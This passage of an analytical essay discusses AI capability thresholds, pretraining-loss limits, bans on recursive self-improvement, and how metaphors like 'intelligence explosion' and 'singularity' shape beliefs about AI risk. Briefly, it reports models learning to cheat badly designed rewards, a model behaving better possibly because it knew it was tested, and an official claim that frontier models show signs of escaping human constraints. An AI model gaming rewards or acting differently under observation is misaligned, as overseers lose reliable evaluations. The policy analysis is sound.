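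It could also arrive very soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The company's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early February 2027 at the recent rate, or in about May 2028 at the old rate.

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

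| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed about equally well, but they compared models that had only been pretrained.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the last part of pretraining works. Weakening the model to stay under a capability limit would lose the company business, because customers pay for general ability rather than a low loss.

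He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledged. The tests covered only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

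Average loss per token also can't be compared directly between companies, because their models split text into tokens differently. If the total loss on a page is 300, a model that splits the page into 400 tokens has an average loss of 0.75, and one that splits it into 500 has an average of 0.60, although both predict the page equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit on loss per token would make them seem closer to the threshold. Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve this problem, but not Kaplan's.

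### Arguments about fixed lines

A company is more likely to stop at a threshold if it chose the threshold in advance. Once a model is finished, the company has already paid for it and can earn money from it, and someone can always argue that it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one. The usual objection to fixed thresholds is that smooth progress gives no reason to put one in any particular place, but a threshold agreed in advance doesn't have to be exactly right to help a company stop.

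The threshold needs a safety margin because nobody can measure AI capability precisely. If a company thinks serious trouble begins at three times the normal pace and its estimates can be off by a third, it should act when it measures twice the normal pace. Who does the measuring also matters, because a company that judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold can usually interpret the results in its own favor. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to that of their own staff, according to 机器之心. These evaluators can settle a dispute over the data more credibly than the company can, but they can't remove the uncertainty from a forecast.

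A more serious difficulty is that a limit on models can create the kind of jump it is meant to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, pointed out that companies would keep finding better algorithms during a halt. If efficiency rose sixfold in a one-year halt, the first large training run afterwards would get all of that gain at once. He preferred limits on computing power, or a delay before companies use new models. Kaplan's essay has a similar idea: a company would wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research, leaving time for safety tests.

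### Explosions and self-improvement in official language

Some official texts refer directly to an intelligence explosion. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival and that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay shows that the idea has official attention in China, but a regulator who wanted to forbid an intelligence explosion would first have to decide which quantity's growth to limit.

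In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine *Reason*, reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with listed "precursor" traits. A ban on precursors could take effect before the danger arrives, but it is useful only if the traits appear before the danger and ordinary systems lack them. The article's objection, as its title indicates, is that existing AI already has some of these traits.

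In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement is a better target than an explosion, because an inspector can check whether AI systems are doing AI research without waiting to see how fast progress becomes. Congress would still have to decide how much of the research AI may do. Banning any help from AI would outlaw the way the leading companies already write their code, while banning only full automation would let AI do 99% of the work, which could still make research up to a hundred times as fast.

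## Whether the words changed the reasoning

I. J. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" now appears in a Chinese Communist Party journal, but a phrase can become popular without changing what anyone believes. Someone who already expects AI progress to speed up may just find the phrase convenient. Three kinds of evidence would suggest that a metaphor shaped a belief.

- *Citation*: people give the image as a reason for their conclusion.
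- *Removal*: the conclusion no longer follows once somebody restates the argument in literal words.
- *Substitution*: people reach different conclusions after reading a different word for the same thing.

Citations of a metaphor can mislead because writers often add an image to a conclusion they reached on other grounds. Removing the metaphor tests whether the argument is sound, but doesn't show why people accept it. Replacing the metaphor with another word isolates its effect, but this usually takes an experiment.

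### Four arguments in literal words

The *chain reaction* metaphor passes the citation test because Yudkowsky openly uses the Chicago pile as a reason to expect little warning. Stated literally, his argument is that a small change in an AI system could decide whether self-improvement dies away or keeps growing. This conditional argument is still valid without the pile, but it gives no reason to think that AI is near the dividing line between those outcomes. Evidence for that has to come from biology and AI research.

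Good's argument can be stated in literal words without losing anything, and he did not offer the *explosion* as a reason for any of it. Turing and Minsky made the argument without using the word, so it probably had little effect on the people who first reasoned this way. But if readers expect a process that nobody can stop, which Good's argument doesn't establish, the word is a plausible reason why.

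Vinge's argument for a *singularity* can also be stated literally, because it rests on the difficulty of modelling minds greater than our own. Hanson's and Nielsen's objections apply equally to both versions. The literal version drops the suggestion of infinite growth and a point of no return. The word *singularity* may have discouraged some people from thinking ahead, though not Vinge.

The replacement of "singularity" with other terms also provides a rough natural experiment. The Singularity Institute dropped the word from its name in 2013, the year Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the same pattern among other writers, who dropped the language of the singularity because it sounded mystical but may have kept its assumptions. If they did keep them, the word was not what sustained those beliefs, though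 it may have helped people adopt them.

The clearest case of influence is the *phase transition*. Steinhardt says that examples of emergence from other sciences supplied about half of what persuaded him, although the AI cases would support his conclusion without them. However, he was comparing cases, not just reacting to a term. He listed his examples, so readers can judge how good they are.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

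Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can affect people who don't notice it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The others mostly proposed social reform.

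Only 3% of the students named the metaphor when asked which part of the text had influenced them most. Nearly everyone else pointed to the statistics. This is a serious problem for the citation test, because a writer influenced by "explosion" might sincerely believe a graph had persuaded them.

In later experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that a single word was enough to influence people's choices, but only when it described crime. Giving a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral text had no effect. The word's position also seemed to matter. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of the "beast" group and 22% of the "virus" group chose to look further into policing or prisons. When it came in the last sentence, the difference disappeared.

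Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, failed to replicate the effect in four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they also asked people for their views beforehand. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they read. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth was designed to be large enough.

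Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer had changed. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement, but Americans surveyed in 2014 saw them as closer to reform. They combined data from the fourth experiment with new data, for a total of 876 people. With the programmes counted as reform, 34% of the "beast" group and 30% of the "virus" group chose enforcement. With the programmes counted as enforcement, the figures were 54% and 61%, reversing the difference.

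Under the new scoring, the effect was significant in the reply's statistical model, which adjusted for traits such as age and politics. But without adjustment, a gap as large as that between 34% and 30% would arise by chance about one time in six. A cleaner experiment in the same paper gave 521 people only two choices, more police patrols or better schools.

The table compares four of these experiments. Its last column gives Cohen's *w*, a measure of effect size where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. The 2014 figures are for people's first choices under the old scoring.

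| Experiment | People compared | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% | 0.18 |
| 2011, one metaphorical word | 246 | 71% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 2014, largest replication | 697 | 53% | 55% | 0.02 |
| 2015, two choices only | 521 | 61% | 53% | 0.09 |

In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor made more difference than whether people were Democrats or Republicans. In the 2015 experiment with two choices, Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 percentage points, while people who read different metaphors differed by less than 8.

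Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and also found an effect, but it was barely significant (one-sided p = 0.034). For this result, they left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included those answers, as the original study did, the result was not significant.

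An average over many topics is better evidence than a single experiment about crime. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. On average, metaphors moved opinion by 0.11 standard deviations compared with literal messages. The effect was 0.04 when researchers changed just the words, and 0.22 when the comparison organised the whole message, as when a news story treats an election as a battle of strategies. With an effect of 0.04, a random reader of the metaphor leans further in its direction than a random reader of the literal text about 51% of the time, compared with about 56% for an effect of 0.22 and 50% for no effect.

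These averages suggest that an isolated mention of a "singularity" changes few minds, and that a whole argument built around the Chicago pile may change more. They may understate the effect on forecasts, because metaphorical words had a larger effect (0.27, plausibly anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48) in the 16 studies that measured beliefs, such as how threatening something is. Researchers may also have tested fairly mild metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyse texts tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors than those who run experiments.

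### Experiments on words for AI

The closest recent experiment tested language that describes AI in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of text explaining language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described how the systems "think and make decisions", while others described their mechanisms. Before and after reading, people answered questions on subjects including loss of human control, jobs and safety testing. The wording made no substantial difference to their answers, and the statistical evidence favoured either no effect or a small one.

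Another 97 people read articles warning about the dangers of AI, and their views changed substantially. One passage compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons, but the articles also made explicit claims about catastrophe, so we can't tell whether the comparison contributed. Because one reading session was enough to change people's views of AI, the lack of effect from human-like wording is more informative.

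Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that wording affects people gradually, through repeated exposure. This matters for the physics terms because some people who write about AI risk have been reading them for decades. Surveys of existing views can't show whether wording has an effect either. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans, but someone who calls AI a thief may distrust it because of the metaphor, or may have chosen the metaphor out of distrust.

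None of these experiments changed a physics term, although such a test would be easy to design. One group could read that AI research may cause "an intelligence explosion" and another that it may cause "a rapid rise in machine intelligence". Both groups would then estimate how long the rise would take and whether anyone could stop it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, researchers would need about 325 people in each group, or about 9,800 for an effect of 0.04.

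### Metaphors in policy

Experiments on the public reveal little about laws, because a few officials write them after long argument. Matthijs Maas's review of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI describes five stages at which comparisons can affect policy: when people develop a technology, study its effects, decide what to regulate, debate the options, and write or interpret the law.

Some of the best examples come from the courts, where plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators described the software as a collage tool that stores compressed copies of its training images. Others compared it to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A judge who accepts the first description is more likely to find copyright infringement, so the comparison could directly affect the result.

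Historical cases are harder to interpret. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and the review links this to a later shift away from research on human-like thinking machines. But the campaign was anti-American and also targeted genetics and linguistics, so the research might have suffered even if nobody had compared people to machines.

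Maas also warns against exaggerating the power of metaphors, noting that most readers of the "virus" text in the crime study still favoured enforcement. None of the 55 comparisons in his survey is an explosion, a singularity or a phase transition. His examples make it plausible that metaphors influence policy, but they are not evidence that these three have.

An essay published by O'Reilly makes the stronger claim that the idea of a coming singularity has shaped technology investment, government policy and economic expectations. It may have, but investors who expected AI to be very profitable had a reason to fund it even if they had never heard the word.

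### Other reasons for the same beliefs

People could have come to expect rapid or dangerous change without any of these metaphors, for example from economic growth theory. Readers can follow Solomonoff's or Kremer's algebra without thinking of a black hole.

Nuclear weapons are another source of influence, one that is easy to confuse with the chain-reaction metaphor. In a 2023 statement quoted by Fisher and Severini, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, repeated scientists' warnings that AI was a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". That comparison concerns the scale of the damage, so it would be just as apt if bombs didn't work by chain reaction.

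Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that science fiction has supplied engineers with ideas for generations and can make a concept seem sound just because it is familiar. Vinge's case partly supports this view, because he came to the limit on prediction through his fiction.

The observed pace of AI is the best-supported explanation for recent changes of opinion, because people such as Cotra have changed their forecasts after new measurements while the words stayed the same. Opinion has also moved towards scepticism. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report a surge of interest in their sceptical view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some people in 2025. But recent progress can't explain why Good expected an explosion in 1959, so earlier writers must have had other reasons.

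Temperament may also play a part. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributed his worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed".

### The charge of apocalyptic thinking

Many critics think the words carry religious expectations. Their usual example is Kurzweil, who traces his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe and calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny". Fisher and Severini recount that he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

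Grba extends the criticism to much of the research on existential risk and repeats a nickname for the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks". El Louadi makes a political version of the criticism, arguing that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the power a few companies already have.

Belief in the singularity does resemble religion. Believers expect a sudden transformation, sometimes give it a date, and think it will bring either paradise or destruction. The resemblance may help explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some astronomers disliked the theory partly because it resembled the biblical creation. Later measurements, above all of radiation left over from the early universe, persuaded most astronomers that he was broadly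 right.

We need evidence to settle the question for AI as well. In November 2025, El Louadi argued that every major recent advance in AI design had come from people and that progress showed no acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since undermined the second claim, but his political argument doesn't depend on it. If progress is accelerating, his concern is stronger, because the companies that control it are likely to become more powerful.

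The origin of a belief matters when people treat agreement as evidence. If a thousand engineers expect a singularity because they read the same novels, their agreement is little more evidence than one engineer's opinion would be.

The belief that transformative AI is inevitable could also help to bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that people who hold this belief feel pressure to build it first. A word that makes the outcome sound fixed might add to that pressure, but rivalry between companies and countries could produce it anyway.

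### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, offer a competing description. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and criticise both optimists and pessimists for treating it as "akin to a separate species". They intend "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI. Like "singularity", the phrase therefore combines several claims, and someone might accept the description of current AI but reject the prediction.

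Calling AI "normal" mainly supports the inference that its effects will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt them. Methods may improve quickly, but where mistakes are dangerous, adoption can lag decades behind because organisations and regulations take time to change. Electricity is a good precedent. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around electric motors. The argument passes the removal test because the evidence for slow adoption is the same whether or not anyone calls AI normal.

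The phrase also discourages people from expecting sudden change, but the argument for that is weaker. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt the technology. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay many of AI's benefits and harms, but it would not prevent rapid progress inside a laboratory.

The choice of electricity as the model also affects the conclusion, because a forecaster who looks only at technologies that needed millions of customers will find mostly gradual change. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were used on Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of fission. One government with a few bombs was enough to change the world, even though the weapons spread slowly afterwards.

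The word "normal" also has misleading associations. Narayanan and Kapoor have to explain that they don't mean AI's effects will be small, much as Vinge had to explain that he didn't mean anything would become infinite. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains why people believe the essay, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong, just as calling the singularity "the rapture of the geeks" doesn't refute the idea.

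In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat their own view and belief in superintelligence as opposing worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to those who hold it. They also ask how reliable people's evidence was if a single product changed their minds. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reduces the dispute to whether AI is normal. But a yes or no doesn't distinguish how fast hospitals adopt AI from how fast AI improves AI, and the first could be slow while the second is fast.
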